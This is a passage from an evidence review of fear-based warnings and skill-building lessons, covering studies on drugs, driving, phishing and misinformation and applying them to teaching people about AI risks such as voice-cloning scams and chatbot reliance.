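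Much of the disagreement comes from which studies each team included. Peters and colleagues accepted only experiments that measured behaviour and varied threat and efficacy independently. Such an experiment needs at least four groups to show the effect of fear with and without a solution. Only six studies qualified. Tannenbaum and colleagues accepted any experiment that varied how frightening the message was, and they counted attitudes and intentions as well as behaviour. If a study measured several of these, they averaged the results.

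An invented experiment shows how both teams could be looking at the same pattern. Researchers send four groups a message about phone scams and count how many people then agree on a password with their families:

| | No instructions | Clear instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Mild message | 10% | 10% |
| Frightening message | 10% | 30% |

Fear makes no difference without instructions and adds 20 percentage points with them. Peters and colleagues would report that fear works only when people know what to do. But a researcher who averaged the two columns would find a 10-point effect and report that fear works.

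This can't be the whole explanation, because Tannenbaum and colleagues looked separately at messages without efficacy statements and still found an effect of 0.21. Many of the people who received those messages may already have known what to do. Smokers, for example, know without reading a leaflet that the solution is to stop smoking. Peters and colleagues are worried about audiences that lack efficacy, but a message without an efficacy statement can still reach an audience that has it.

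The other possibility is that the 0.21 partly reflects changes in opinion. Tannenbaum and colleagues say their results were consistent when they analysed attitudes, intentions and behaviour separately, but there are exceptions. When messages stressed only how severe the consequences were, the interval for behaviour was −0.08 to 0.42, so these messages may not have changed behaviour. When messages also stressed that the audience was personally at risk, the interval was 0.24 to 0.63. This matters for warnings about AI because it is easy to describe a terrible outcome and forget to explain why it could happen to the reader.

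Neither meta-analysis settles what happens when efficacy is low. Six studies are too few to distinguish no effect from a small benefit or a small harm. The finding of "no identified circumstances" in which fear appeals backfire is about averages, which can hide bad results in single experiments. In one of the studies in Tannenbaum and colleagues' data, messages urged people with bulimia to seek help. The frightening message had an effect of 1.40 when it presented seeking help as easy and −0.60 when it presented it as hard. These figures are very imprecise, with only 22 people in each comparison, but they fit what Witte would predict.

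In another experiment in the same data, from 1974, Smart and Fejer gave people frightening messages about drugs and asked about their intentions. The effect was very large for a fictional drug (1.66). For marijuana, it was −0.05 among people who had not used it and −0.17 among those who had, and either figure could be due to chance. People had no experience that could contradict a warning about a drug that did not exist. Most teenagers already use AI, and a pupil who has used chatbots for two years without any obvious harm has plenty of experience that could contradict a warning about it.

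Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, combined 158 comparisons that measured intentions or behaviour to find out which kind of efficacy information matters. The overall effect was 0.31. Messages stating that the recommended action works had an effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for messages that left this out. Reassuring people that they could carry out the action, or teaching them how, made no clear difference (0.29 with it and 0.31 without).

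This is awkward for anyone who favours skill building, and it conflicts with *Sixty years of fear appeal research* (2014), which concluded that self-efficacy is especially important. But the evidence on this point is weak, because only one study in Bigsby and Albarracín's collection varied the two kinds of efficacy separately. They mostly had to compare different experiments on different subjects. A sentence or two of reassurance is also much less than the practice pupils get in a good drug education course.

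Their meta-analysis also isn't independent support for Tannenbaum and colleagues, because Albarracín worked on both and the later one reuses about half of the earlier samples. Only about 13% of its samples were made up of children or teenagers, and nearly half were made up of people aged 18 to 22.

Some fields have even less evidence on behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* covers 54 articles. Fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one study measured whether people got vaccinated. In that study, researchers showed people a flipchart about tetanus with or without a fear appeal, and vaccination rates did not differ.

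### Prison visits and drug advertisements

Some attempts to frighten young people have been much more intense than experiments with leaflets and videos. In "Scared Straight" programmes, which became famous in the United States in the 1970s, teenagers who had broken the law or seemed likely to do so visited a prison. Inmates described life there, often aggressively, to try to put them off crime.

Petrosino and colleagues (2013) reviewed these programmes for Cochrane and found nine trials from eight American states, with 946 young people, nearly all male. Researchers had assigned some to a visit and others to no visit, then compared how many went on to offend. The seven trials with usable results gave an odds ratio of 1.68 (1.20 to 2.36) for offending after a visit. If 30% of the teenagers would have offended without a visit, about 42% would with one. Petrosino and colleagues concluded that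 the programmes did more harm than doing nothing.

In *The 40-year debate*, Pappas and Dent (2021) combined 48 reviews and meta-analyses of programmes for young offenders and found that the programmes reduced reoffending on average. If about half of untreated offenders reoffend, the average effect would be a fall of roughly 9 percentage points.

One possible explanation, based on Witte's model, is that the visits made prison vivid but gave teenagers little help with the friends, boredom or anger that got them into trouble. The trials did not test this against other explanations, such as the teenagers admiring the inmates or influencing each other on the day out. The visits also involved much more than a message, and Tannenbaum and colleagues did not include any of these trials in the studies they combined. Their finding that fear appeals do not backfire therefore does not extend to programmes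 like this.

The Montana Meth Project came closer to an ordinary publicity campaign. From 2005, it ran many graphic advertisements about methamphetamine on television, radio and billboards, showing teenagers with rotting teeth and ruined skin. Its message was to avoid the drug completely, and its slogan was "Not Even Once". Its supporters soon pointed out that the share of Montana teenagers who had used the drug fell by about 45% between 2005 and 2007, and other states copied the campaign.

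The economist D. Mark Anderson re-examined this claim in *Does Information Matter?* (2010), using the surveys of risky behaviour that American high schools conduct every two years. Methamphetamine use among Montana's teenagers had already been falling before the first advertisement. Once he allowed for that trend, he could not detect any effect of the campaign. He got the same result when he compared the change in Montana with changes among people not exposed to the advertisements.

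Anderson's analysis removes the main evidence that the advertisements worked. It does not prove that they did nothing, since a small effect would be hard to detect in surveys of a drug that few teenagers use. The same mistake would be easy to make with AI. If a school ran a frightening campaign about companion chatbots just as teenagers were losing interest in them, the campaign would look successful even if it had no effect.

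### Frightening messages about technology

Few experiments on messages about AI risk have both presented a real threat and measured what people then did. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, showed headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it but no less worried about present harms such as misinformation. The experiments measured only opinions, so they can't show whether worried people protect themselves better.

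Bo and colleagues and the researchers at TRR 318 measured behaviour, but their warnings did not threaten people with harm. The third project measured opinion, and none of the three tested a frightening message together with instructions.

Research on computer security is closer to what a school or government needs. *When information security depends on font size* describes an experiment with nearly 1,500 people. The most prominent and threatening warning produced more fear and stronger intentions to take precautions than the least prominent and threatening one. The groups did not differ significantly in how vulnerable people felt.

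In *Using protection motivation theory in the design of nudges to improve online security behaviour*, Van Bavel and colleagues (2019) also measured behaviour, using an online experiment with 2,024 internet users in five European countries. Some participants received advice on how to reduce their risk, some a warning about what could happen if they didn't, and some both. The advice and the warning each led to safer behaviour, but the advice worked better, and adding the warning to it didn't improve the result.

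That result doesn't fit the claim by Peters and colleagues that efficacy matters only when the threat is high. Perhaps most internet users are already worried enough about hackers. If people are as worried about AI scams, a campaign could leave out most of the frightening material and spend the time teaching them what to do.

### Rewriting a warning about cloned voices

Suppose a city wants to warn older residents about scammers who use AI to imitate a relative's voice. A first draft might read: "The next time your grandson rings you in tears, it may not be him. Criminals can steal his voice and take your life savings. You will not be able to tell the difference."

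The threat is clear, but the reader doesn't learn what to do about it. The last sentence even suggests that nothing can be done. A reader might become suspicious of every call from family, or decide that this only happens to other people. The version below teaches one action.

| Sentence | What it is for |
|---|---|
| "Scammers can use AI to copy a relative's voice and ring you asking for money." | Explains the threat |
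| "Americans reported losing $893 million to scams involving AI in 2025." | Severity |
| "If someone in your family posts videos online, a scammer could copy their voice." | Susceptibility |
| "Agree on a family password this week. Ask for it if a relative rings in an emergency and needs money." | The action |
| "A scammer can copy a voice from a video, but not a password you have never shared online." | Response efficacy |
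| "Choose two ordinary words that everyone will remember, and try it out on your next call." | Self-efficacy |
| "If the caller doesn't know it, hang up and ring your relative on the number you already have." | What to do if the action fails |

This version drops the weeping grandson because Tannenbaum and colleagues found no benefit in going from moderate to strong fear. The response efficacy sentence needs the most care because response efficacy is what helped in Bigsby and Albarracín's meta-analysis. The sentence also has to be true. A password doesn't protect against a fake message from a bank, so the city shouldn't promise that it stops AI scams in general.

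A family only has to agree on a password once, and fear appeals work best at promoting one-off actions like this. Remembering to ask for the password, perhaps two years later and in a panic, is much harder. A leaflet may be enough to get families to choose a password, but a class at a library or community centre could have people practise asking for it by taking turns to play the caller. The caller could also make excuses, such as "I've hit my head and can't remember it". A real grandson may also forget the password, which is why the last sentence in the table matters.

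The city could test these messages by randomly assigning resident volunteers to receive the frightening draft, the full rewrite, or the rewrite without the threat in its first three sentences. A few months later, researchers would phone them with a harmless imitation of the scam and count how many asked for the password or hung up and called back. If the version without the threat did just as well, the city could leave the threat out.

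## Checking whether a lesson makes things worse

The city in that example should also check whether any of its messages leave residents less safe than no message would. Researchers call a change opposite to the intended one a backfire effect, and the prison visits show that it can be large. Avoidance messages and skill building tend to go wrong in different ways, so an evaluator should check each for different problems.

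### Orders that people resent

The most familiar worry about avoidance messages is reactance. In theory, people who feel that a message takes away their freedom to choose become angry, think of objections, and then ignore the message or do the forbidden thing to prove they still can. "You must never use a chatbot" should provoke more reactance than "You could try a first draft on your own".

*Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) combined 33 studies of these steps. Its results are correlations, which run from −1 to 1. Commanding language went with more anger (0.21), and anger went with being less persuaded (−0.23). If anger were the only route, multiplying the two would give the link between commanding language and persuasion:

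0.21 × −0.23 = −0.05

Reactance therefore seems real, but its effect on persuasion is probably small. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined 35 health studies with 10,658 participants and found that results varied widely. Petrova (2026), in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, found that reactance was consistently but weakly associated with less persuasion. The number of forceful features in a message also didn't predict how strongly people reacted, so deleting every "must" from a leaflet may not help much.

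Most of this research measures only opinions and intentions. In *Reactance to anti-binge drinking messages*, Shorey-Fennell and Magnan (2019) also asked 244 young adults who had never attended college about their behaviour. Participants' immediate anger and objections affected what they intended to do, but may not have influenced their longer-term decisions.

Students' answers about AI bans don't suggest much reactance either. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) reports a survey at Middlebury, an American liberal arts college, in which 52.5% of students said they would be likely to use AI if it were unrestricted, compared with 13.3% under a ban. Each student rated all the policies, which may have exaggerated the difference. To avoid this, Carvajal and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent one policy, and found that a ban reduced intended use by 20.7 percentage points among men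 and 37.2 among women. Students may not do what they say, though, and a college rule carries penalties that a poster doesn't.

### Warnings that make something look common

A warning can also give people the impression that everybody else is doing what it warns against. A pupil who hears in assembly that AI cheating is "everywhere" may conclude that it is normal. Researchers sometimes call this norm signalling, and the best-known evidence for it comes from an American advertising campaign against marijuana.

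Hornik, Jacobsohn and colleagues (2008), in *Effects of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on youths*, evaluated the campaign by interviewing nationally representative groups of young people at home. They did this four times between September 1999 and June 2004, with 8,117 participants in the first round and 5,126 in the last. The campaign was national, so they had no control group. Instead they tested whether teenagers who had seen more advertisements in one round thought or behaved differently by the next.

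Most of their analyses showed no effect, and the exceptions favoured marijuana:

| More exposure to the advertisements predicted | Gamma (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Intention to avoid marijuana | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.01) |
| Belief that others disapprove of it | −0.05 (−0.08 to −0.02) |
| Starting to use it | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.22) |

Gamma measures how often two things rise together. A gamma of 0.11 means that when one teenager started using marijuana and another did not, and they had seen different amounts of advertising, the one who started had seen more about 56% of the time. If there were no link, the figure would be 50%.

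An earlier report on the same evaluation, quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Evaluation Shows Poor Results for ONDCP Youth Antidrug Media Campaign*, found that teenagers who had seen more of the advertisements also thought that more young people used marijuana. The evaluators thought this belief might link the advertisements to the later increase in use. *Peer substance use overestimation among French university students* also found that students who remembered seeing many cannabis campaigns in the past month were more likely to overestimate how many of their peers used cannabis.

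Neither survey proves that publicity changed anyone's beliefs. Teenagers whose friends smoke marijuana may pay more attention to advertisements about it, and they also have good reason to think that use is common. Hornik and colleagues reduced this problem by measuring exposure before behaviour, but they could not remove it. They also ran many analyses, and the confidence interval for the effect on starting marijuana use reaches zero. They conclude that the campaign probably did no good and may have done delayed harm.

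Other studies of the campaign had more favourable results. *Health education interventions to reduce cannabis and tobacco smoking-related harms*, a review, describes an analysis of 2,993 adolescents in which cannabis users who liked the advertisements later used less. There was no such link among non-users, and people who are ready to cut down may like such advertisements more. The government later relaunched the campaign as "Above the Influence", which presented avoiding marijuana as a sign of independence. Michael Slater and colleagues, whom Drug Policy Facts also quotes, found no sign of the earlier harm in the new version, and teenagers who saw more of it were less likely to start using marijuana. The new theme may have avoided both reactance and norm signalling, but this evidence has the same weaknesses as the evidence against the old campaign.

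A campaign about AI is less likely to do this kind of damage where pupils already know how common AI use is. Students at Middlebury guessed on average that 64.5% of their peers regularly used it for schoolwork, and 62.0% reported using it at least occasionally. The danger is probably greater for less common behaviour, such as relying on a companion chatbot for emotional support. A school that calls this an epidemic may persuade lonely pupils that it is normal for people their age.

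### Exaggerated warnings

If a warning about chatbots turns out to be exaggerated, pupils may also dismiss the parts that were true, or the next warning from the same teacher. There is little evidence on this. The 1974 experiment with marijuana and a fictional drug fits the idea, but it didn't test whether people stopped trusting the source.

The risk deserves attention with AI because true warnings go out of date. A few years ago it was fair to warn that chatbots can't do school mathematics, but a pupil who hears that now can disprove it in seconds. Warnings about things that change slowly, such as how a lack of practice affects skills, should last longer.

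An exaggerated warning can also do harm when people believe it. Some Title V pupils ended up with too low an opinion of condoms. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that people who learn to spot AI-generated faces often start rejecting real photographs.

### Driving courses that raised confidence

Skill building can fail if people gain more confidence than skill and then take more risks. Driver training provides the best evidence, because researchers can count crashes.

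*Phase 2 in the Driver Education* (Glad, 1988) measured the effects of Norwegian courses in driving in the dark and on slippery surfaces. When drivers took them as part of their basic training, neither course affected accidents. In a second phase of training, the slippery-road course increased men's accident risk for a couple of years, while the course on driving in the dark reduced it. Neither affected women's risk. The difference between the courses suggests that extra training isn't dangerous in itself. Perhaps driving in the dark shows drivers how little they can see, while practicing on a skid pan convinces them that they can control a skid, but this is a guess.

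Finland made skid training compulsory in 1990. *Does increased confidence among novice drivers imply decrease safety* describes a questionnaire sent to 41,000 new drivers, half of whom had qualified the year before the change. Three-quarters replied. The drivers with skid training had as many accidents on slippery roads as those without it. In a smaller survey of 1,300 drivers, those with skid training were also more confident in their skills and less afraid of slippery roads. The groups qualified in different years, so a difference in winter weather could have hidden an effect.

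*How useful is additional training after driving licence acquisition?*, from the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV, gives a likely explanation. Correcting a skid requires complicated and sometimes counterintuitive movements, and a short course can't make them automatic. Drivers leave believing they have mastered the skill, and take risks they would otherwise have avoided. Professional drivers may be affected too, since International Fleet World's *IRF paper outlines adverse effects of skid training* reports that a short Norwegian course for lorry drivers also seemed to increase crashes. The article reports the same of Finland's compulsory course, but that conflicts with the survey of 41,000 drivers.

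*Post-licence driver education for the prevention of road traffic crashes*, by Ker, Roberts and colleagues, reviewed trials of other driving courses, for people who already had a licence. It found no evidence that the courses prevented crashes or injuries. With nearly 300,000 participants for some outcomes, the review had enough data to rule out even a modest benefit. It may still overstate the courses' effect, since some disappointing trials had probably gone unpublished.

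Like a skid course, an hour-long lesson on spotting a chatbot's mistakes teaches people to get out of a situation they could often have avoided. A pupil who thinks she can recognise a wrong answer may be more willing to ask a chatbot about a medicine's dose. A safer lesson would also teach her which questions to take to a pharmacist, as a good driving instructor teaches people to slow down before they reach ice.

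### Confidence among people who know about AI

The closest AI evidence comes from *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), a study from Aalto University in Finland. Americans answered 20 logic questions from the law-school admission test and then guessed how many they had got right. In the second experiment, participants could earn extra money for an accurate guess, and some worked without AI.

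| | Average score | Average guess | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, with ChatGPT | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Second experiment, with ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Second experiment, without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

Participants with ChatGPT also filled in a 31-item questionnaire about their AI literacy. Those who rated their technical understanding higher did not score any better, but they overestimated their scores by more, with a correlation of 0.21 in the first experiment and 0.20 in the second. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence".

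The experiments can't establish that, because nobody received any training. The questionnaire measured how much people thought they knew, and people who exaggerate their knowledge of AI may well exaggerate their test scores too. A correlation of 0.2 explains only about 4% of the differences between people. The correlation was weaker for critical appraisal (0.10, which could be chance, and 0.14), the part of AI literacy most schools would want to teach. People without AI overestimated their scores just as much, so ChatGPT did not cause the overconfidence in the second experiment.

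Studies of actual lessons have had mixed results. In *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026), students' confidence that they could detect false statements by AI rose from 2.9 to 4.1 on a five-point scale, a very large effect (effect size 1.45). But the study did not test whether they could actually detect them, so the result fits a course like the Finnish skid training as well as it fits a good one.

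*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes an experiment with 274 people, some of whom played the part of a chatbot in training. Those players rated their AI literacy higher afterwards than the control group did, but their trust in AI fell by about as much as the control group's. Clerc and colleagues found that their workshop for French pupils had clearer effects on the pupils' behaviour than on their self-ratings. A lesson can therefore improve pupils' behaviour without making them feel like experts.

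### Corrections of false beliefs

"The backfire effect" usually refers to the claim that correcting a false belief strengthens it. People sometimes cite it as a reason not to correct mistakes at all. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported in 2010 that, after reading a correction, some American conservatives believed more firmly that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction.

In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for this effect across 52 political issues, with more than 10,000 participants. According to Flynn and Li, they did not find it in any experiment, even when the false claim came from a politician on the participant's own side. They told the journalism organisation Poynter (2016) that most people moved at least some way towards the facts. Other researchers have mostly failed to find the effect too.

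Telling pupils that a chatbot's confident tone doesn't indicate accuracy is therefore unlikely to convince them of the opposite. This doesn't make the other risks any less likely. The Finnish drivers became less afraid of ice without believing anything false about it more firmly.

### Whether lessons in safe use create users

Trials of sex and alcohol education give little support to the fear, common among parents and teachers, that lessons in using AI safely will encourage pupils to use it. Pupils who received comprehensive sex education had somewhat less sex on average, and pupils who learned safer drinking in the STAMPP alcohol programme were less likely to drink heavily.

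Researchers know much less about the effects of lessons on AI. Few trials have counted how many pupils started using AI because of a lesson. *Gen AI Platform for Teachers*, a registered randomised trial, is designed to measure whether access and training change how often teachers use AI and for which tasks, but it studies teachers rather than pupils.

AI lessons may also differ in an important way from sex and alcohol education, because teachers often have pupils use a chatbot in class, some of them for the first time. A lesson can also advertise a product by accident. Only 10% of Middlebury students knew that their college gave them free access to Microsoft Copilot, so a class that mentioned it would alert nearly all of them to the offer.

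Where most pupils already use chatbots, the more likely problem is that a lesson introduces them to new kinds of use. Of the Middlebury students who used AI, 85% asked it to explain concepts, but only 25% admitted to having it write essays. A teacher who has a chatbot write an essay to criticise the result could show the other 75% how easy it is. A printed example of a bad AI essay would make the same point with less temptation. With younger children, the teacher can do all the typing.

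### Warning signs and a rule for stopping

Organisers can look for most of these problems by asking the taught pupils and a control group a few questions before and after the lesson.

| Possible harm | Warning sign in the taught group |
|---|---|
| Reactance | More pupils say that they plan to use AI in the way the lesson opposed |
| Norm signalling | Pupils' estimates of how many classmates do it move above the real figure |
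| Loss of trust | Fewer pupils say they would believe the teacher's next warning, or ask for help |
| Overconfidence | The gap between pupils' guessed and actual scores on a test of spotting errors widens |
| New use | More pupils start using AI, or start using it for essays or emotional support |
| Blanket distrust | Pupils reject more of the right answers |

Pupils hiding their AI use is another warning sign. *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of Students' AI Use Concealment Intention* (2026) links stigma and unclear policies to a greater fear of being judged, and that fear to a stronger intention to conceal AI use. If pupils declare less AI use on their homework but report as much as before in an anonymous survey, the lesson has probably taught them to hide it.

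Records of what people do are better still. In *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 214 chatbots that 87 educators had built during an AI literacy course, along with more than 17,000 messages from a year and a half of use. Schools would need to be more careful with children's messages, but they could collect chats from supervised exercises.

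A warning sign is a reason to examine the lesson more closely and perhaps rewrite part of it. Organisers should decide whether to stop a programme based on the behaviour it was meant to change, not on pupils' beliefs or confidence. They should choose that behaviour before the first lesson and write down how much worse the taught pupils would have to do than the control group for the programme to stop. Otherwise, people who have worked on a programme for a year will find reasons to continue.

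The organisers should also require less evidence to stop a lesson than to declare it a success. If the alternative is the usual lesson, stopping by mistake does little harm. In the earlier example, pupils accept 52% of wrong AI answers without the lesson. A reasonable rule would be to stop if the taught pupils' acceptance rate is at least 5 percentage points higher than the control group's. The table shows roughly how often they would stop, assuming classes of 25 and classmates who resemble each other as much as before.

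| True effect of the lesson | 35 classes per arm | 5 classes per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points better | almost never | 5% |
| No effect | 8% | 30% |
| 5 points worse | 50% | 50% |
| 10 points worse | 92% | 71% |

With 35 classes per arm, the rule would catch most lessons that do serious damage and stop few harmless ones. With five, it is not much use, and a small pilot can at best detect very large harm. Checking more often also makes a false alarm more likely, and two checks could raise the chance from 8% to as much as 16%.

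One of those checks should still come well after the teaching ends, because the Norwegian drivers' extra risk lasted a couple of years and any harm from the marijuana advertisements was delayed. Some events should stop a lesson even without statistical evidence of harm, such as a pupil in distress confiding in a companion chatbot that he first encountered in class.

A school that doesn't want to leave half its pupils out can randomly assign each class to have the lesson in autumn or in spring. The spring classes serve as the control group until their lesson, which the school can cancel if the autumn results are bad.

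## Judging how far these results carry over to AI

A trial of that kind takes a year or more, and most schools will choose a programme before they have results. Until then they can only argue from other subjects, as Nurenberg does when he expects "just say no" to fail for AI because it failed for drugs and sex. Written out in full, the argument for teaching people to use AI safely has four premises:

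- Many people already use AI, and it is hard to stop them.
- Whether they come to harm depends on how they use it.
- People with the right skills come to less harm.
- Lessons can teach those skills.

Sex and drug educators could assume that most of the four premises were true, and their trials mainly tested whether lessons work. All four premises are open to question for AI.

### Where AI differs from sex and drugs

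Chatbot use is more common among teenagers than the behaviour in most of the earlier trials. About half of the young people in the Title V trial had had sex by an average age of 16 and a half, while 73% of American 13-year-olds have tried a chatbot. A message asking pupils to wait would therefore come too late for more of them. But this depends on what they use chatbots for. McClain and colleagues estimated that only 12% of American teenagers had turned to chatbots for emotional support. If that is right, and not the much higher JED figure, a message against this use could still reach most pupils before they start.

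Schools and employers may also require people to use AI, but none require them to use marijuana. Few people can plan to avoid AI for life, so an avoidance message needs a more limited goal, such as waiting until a certain age or doing certain tasks without AI. This is closer to the goal of Jemmott's course, which was for pupils to delay sex until they were better prepared, than to the federal programme's goal of abstinence until marriage.

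AI use may be easier to prevent than sex, because a few companies run the popular chatbots and could check users' ages. The trials of abstinence education also tested only the effect of asking teenagers not to do something. They didn't test making it harder to do, so the failure of "just say no" is weak evidence against blocks and age limits.

How people use AI determines the harm for only some behaviours. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine is much safer if they then check with a pharmacist, just as sex is safer with a condom. But a pupil who has a chatbot write her essay misses the practice, however carefully she checks the result. The safe way to use AI here is to write the essay first and perhaps ask for comments afterwards, so a good lesson in safe use would have to recommend some abstinence. The case for skill building is strongest for cloned-voice scams, which people can't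 prevent by avoiding AI themselves.

AI has larger benefits than drugs do, which changes what counts as success. Drug educators can treat almost any fall in use as a gain, since a pupil who never tries marijuana misses little. But a pupil who refuses all help from AI may miss good explanations and correct answers, and an evaluator should count that as a loss.

AI's harms can also be slow and hard to notice. A pupil who drinks too much feels ill the next morning, but one who lets a chatbot do her homework gets a good mark and no sign of what she hasn't learned. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) similarly suggests that people overestimate their skill at spotting fake pictures because they remember their correct guesses and often never find out that a picture fooled them. This could make lessons more valuable, because experience won't teach people the same thing, but also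 harder to put into practice, because pupils see no harm from ignoring them.

Finally, AI products change within months, whereas condoms work the same way they did when the first trials began. This is a reason to teach procedures that work however good the technology becomes, such as hanging up and calling a relative back, before teaching people to look for particular mistakes in AI output.

Researchers have tested some of these points on digital risks that are closer to AI than sex or alcohol.

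### Phishing training

Phishing emails trick people into clicking a harmful link or typing in a password. Many employers send their staff harmless imitations, and anyone who clicks sees a page of advice. These exercises resemble using a fake scam to test an AI lesson, and they measure what people do during an ordinary working day.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), analysed an eight-month randomised trial of 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system. Each employee received one fake phishing email a month and was assigned to one of four kinds of advice page or to a control group, whose members saw only an error message when they clicked. Employees in the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often on average (odds ratio 0.905, interval 0.863 to 0.950), which is about one fewer click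 for every 60 emails.

The wording of the email made far more difference than the training did:

| Subject of the fake email | Clicked, control group | Clicked, the four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login | 3.4% | 1.0% to 1.3% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3% to 9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4% to 20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |

By the end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had avoided the first seven emails. A scammer with AI can write many versions of a message and keep the ones that work, so the bottom row is probably a better guide to the future than the top one.

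One reason for the small effect is that few people read the advice. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive session, in which they had to answer questions about an example email, were 19% less likely to click later than those who got the same training and didn't finish it. People who finished a plain-text page did no better than those who didn't. Ho and colleagues take this as some evidence that the interactive lesson taught something, because if finishing were only a sign that an employee was careful, finishing either kind should predict fewer clicks. That is reasonable, but answering every question takes more patience than scrolling to the bottom of a page, so those who finished the interactive version may still have been unusually careful.

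Pupils in a classroom can't close the lesson after ten seconds, so a school might do better than this. But at the hospital, employees who had taken the compulsory annual security course in the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year before. Nearly everyone had presumably taken the course at some time, so this comparison can't show that it is useless, only that taking it recently made no visible difference.

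Earlier results were worse. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) describes a trial that sent half of the employees who clicked to a voluntary training page. In the group with the page, 801 employees clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the group without it. A smaller follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found that training helped slightly. But according to Ho and colleagues, employees who received only a warning about the consequences of failing again did just as well. If so, the training helped mostly by reminding people that phishing exists, which a short warning can do more cheaply.

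### Internet-safety lessons in schools

American schools have taught internet safety for years without knowing much about whether it works. Be Internet Awesome is a free Google curriculum for children aged about 8 to 12. It has five lessons on topics such as passwords, scams, kindness and asking adults for help, and includes role play, discussions and online games. In the 2018–19 school year, researchers randomly assigned schools to teach it right away or to wait, and analysed results from 1,072 pupils in 14 schools.

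Two to three months after the lessons, pupils' odds of correctly explaining "catfishing" (using a false identity online) were about twice as high as in the control schools. Pupils were also more confident that they knew what to do if someone was mean to them online (odds ratio 1.34). But the researchers found no clear improvement in any of the behaviours they asked about, including checking privacy settings, asking a parent for help, and treating other people decently. Pupils who had the lessons were more likely to report harassing others (odds ratio 1.96), though this could be due to chance.

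The trial could have missed modest benefits because it included only fourteen schools, 30% of the pupils who filled in the first questionnaire had no usable second one, and two control schools taught internet safety of their own. Many of the children weren't yet posting anything online, so there was little privacy behaviour to change. Still, the result looks much like that of drug courses that only give information, although this curriculum included the activities those courses lack.

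Lessons can also spread widely before anyone tests them. The American non-profit Common Sense says that over 70% of the country's schools use its Digital Citizenship lessons. The University of New Hampshire planned to evaluate them in the 2024–25 school year.

### Telling true news from false

Media-literacy lessons teach people to judge information, for example by checking who published it. A related method, inoculation or "prebunking", shows people a weak example of a misleading claim or trick and explains what is wrong with it, in the hope of helping them resist the real thing later. In *Correcting U.S. Election Misinformation*, Nyhan, Stainfield and Weaver (2024) note that prebunking and later corrections have reduced false beliefs about climate change and public health.

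A fall in false beliefs may only mean that people have become more suspicious of everything. To check for this, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, asked people to rate the accuracy of both true and false claims. Before giving their ratings, the 6,127 participants in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong saw two Facebook posts containing a fact-check, a news story about misinformation or media-literacy tips.

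Tips on spotting fake news slightly reduced Americans' belief in false claims, but by less than half as much as the fact-checks did. Tips on spotting biased news did worse, making Americans and Poles more sceptical of true claims without clearly reducing their belief in false ones. Neither set of tips significantly improved people's ability to tell true from false in any of the three places. When the researchers questioned the Americans again a week later, all the effects had disappeared.

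Fake-news tips did not significantly increase scepticism about true claims in the study by Hoes and colleagues, so the results don't quite support their conclusion that all the methods they tested reduce belief in both false and true information. The broader worry about general suspicion is still sound. Most people see far more accurate news than false news, so the harm from a small increase in suspicion can outweigh the benefit of a somewhat larger fall in false beliefs. The same applies to chatbots that are usually right.

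Another evaluation of Facebook's tips had better results. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, describe a 2020 study in which the tips improved Americans' ability to tell true news from false by 26.5%, though that improvement didn't last either. They also cite research in which people who searched online to check a false story sometimes ended up believing it more. This complicates the premise that the right skills reduce harm, because most AI lessons recommend looking things up. Pupils probably need to learn which sources to trust as well as how to search.

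### Spotting AI-made faces

Some lessons teach people to recognise AI-made pictures by their flaws, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or hair that blends into the skin. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) showed people a mix of real faces and faces made by StyleGAN3, a generator from 2021. Ordinary participants identified only 31% of the AI faces, and on the whole they found the fakes more convincing than the photographs. A separate group identified 51% after five minutes of training with examples and feedback.

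Even after this improvement, the trained group did about as well as guessing, because their scores imply that they also rejected about half of the real faces. The training helped "super-recognizers", people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, by a similar amount. But untrained super-recognizers started higher, identifying 41% of the fakes, and trained ones identified 64% and did clearly better than chance.

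Several other courses made people better at spotting fakes but worse at recognizing real pictures as real. Kamali and colleagues describe one that raised accuracy on AI faces by nearly 20 percentage points and lowered accuracy on real faces by 5. They report the same pattern for the training that Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025) tested in *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*.

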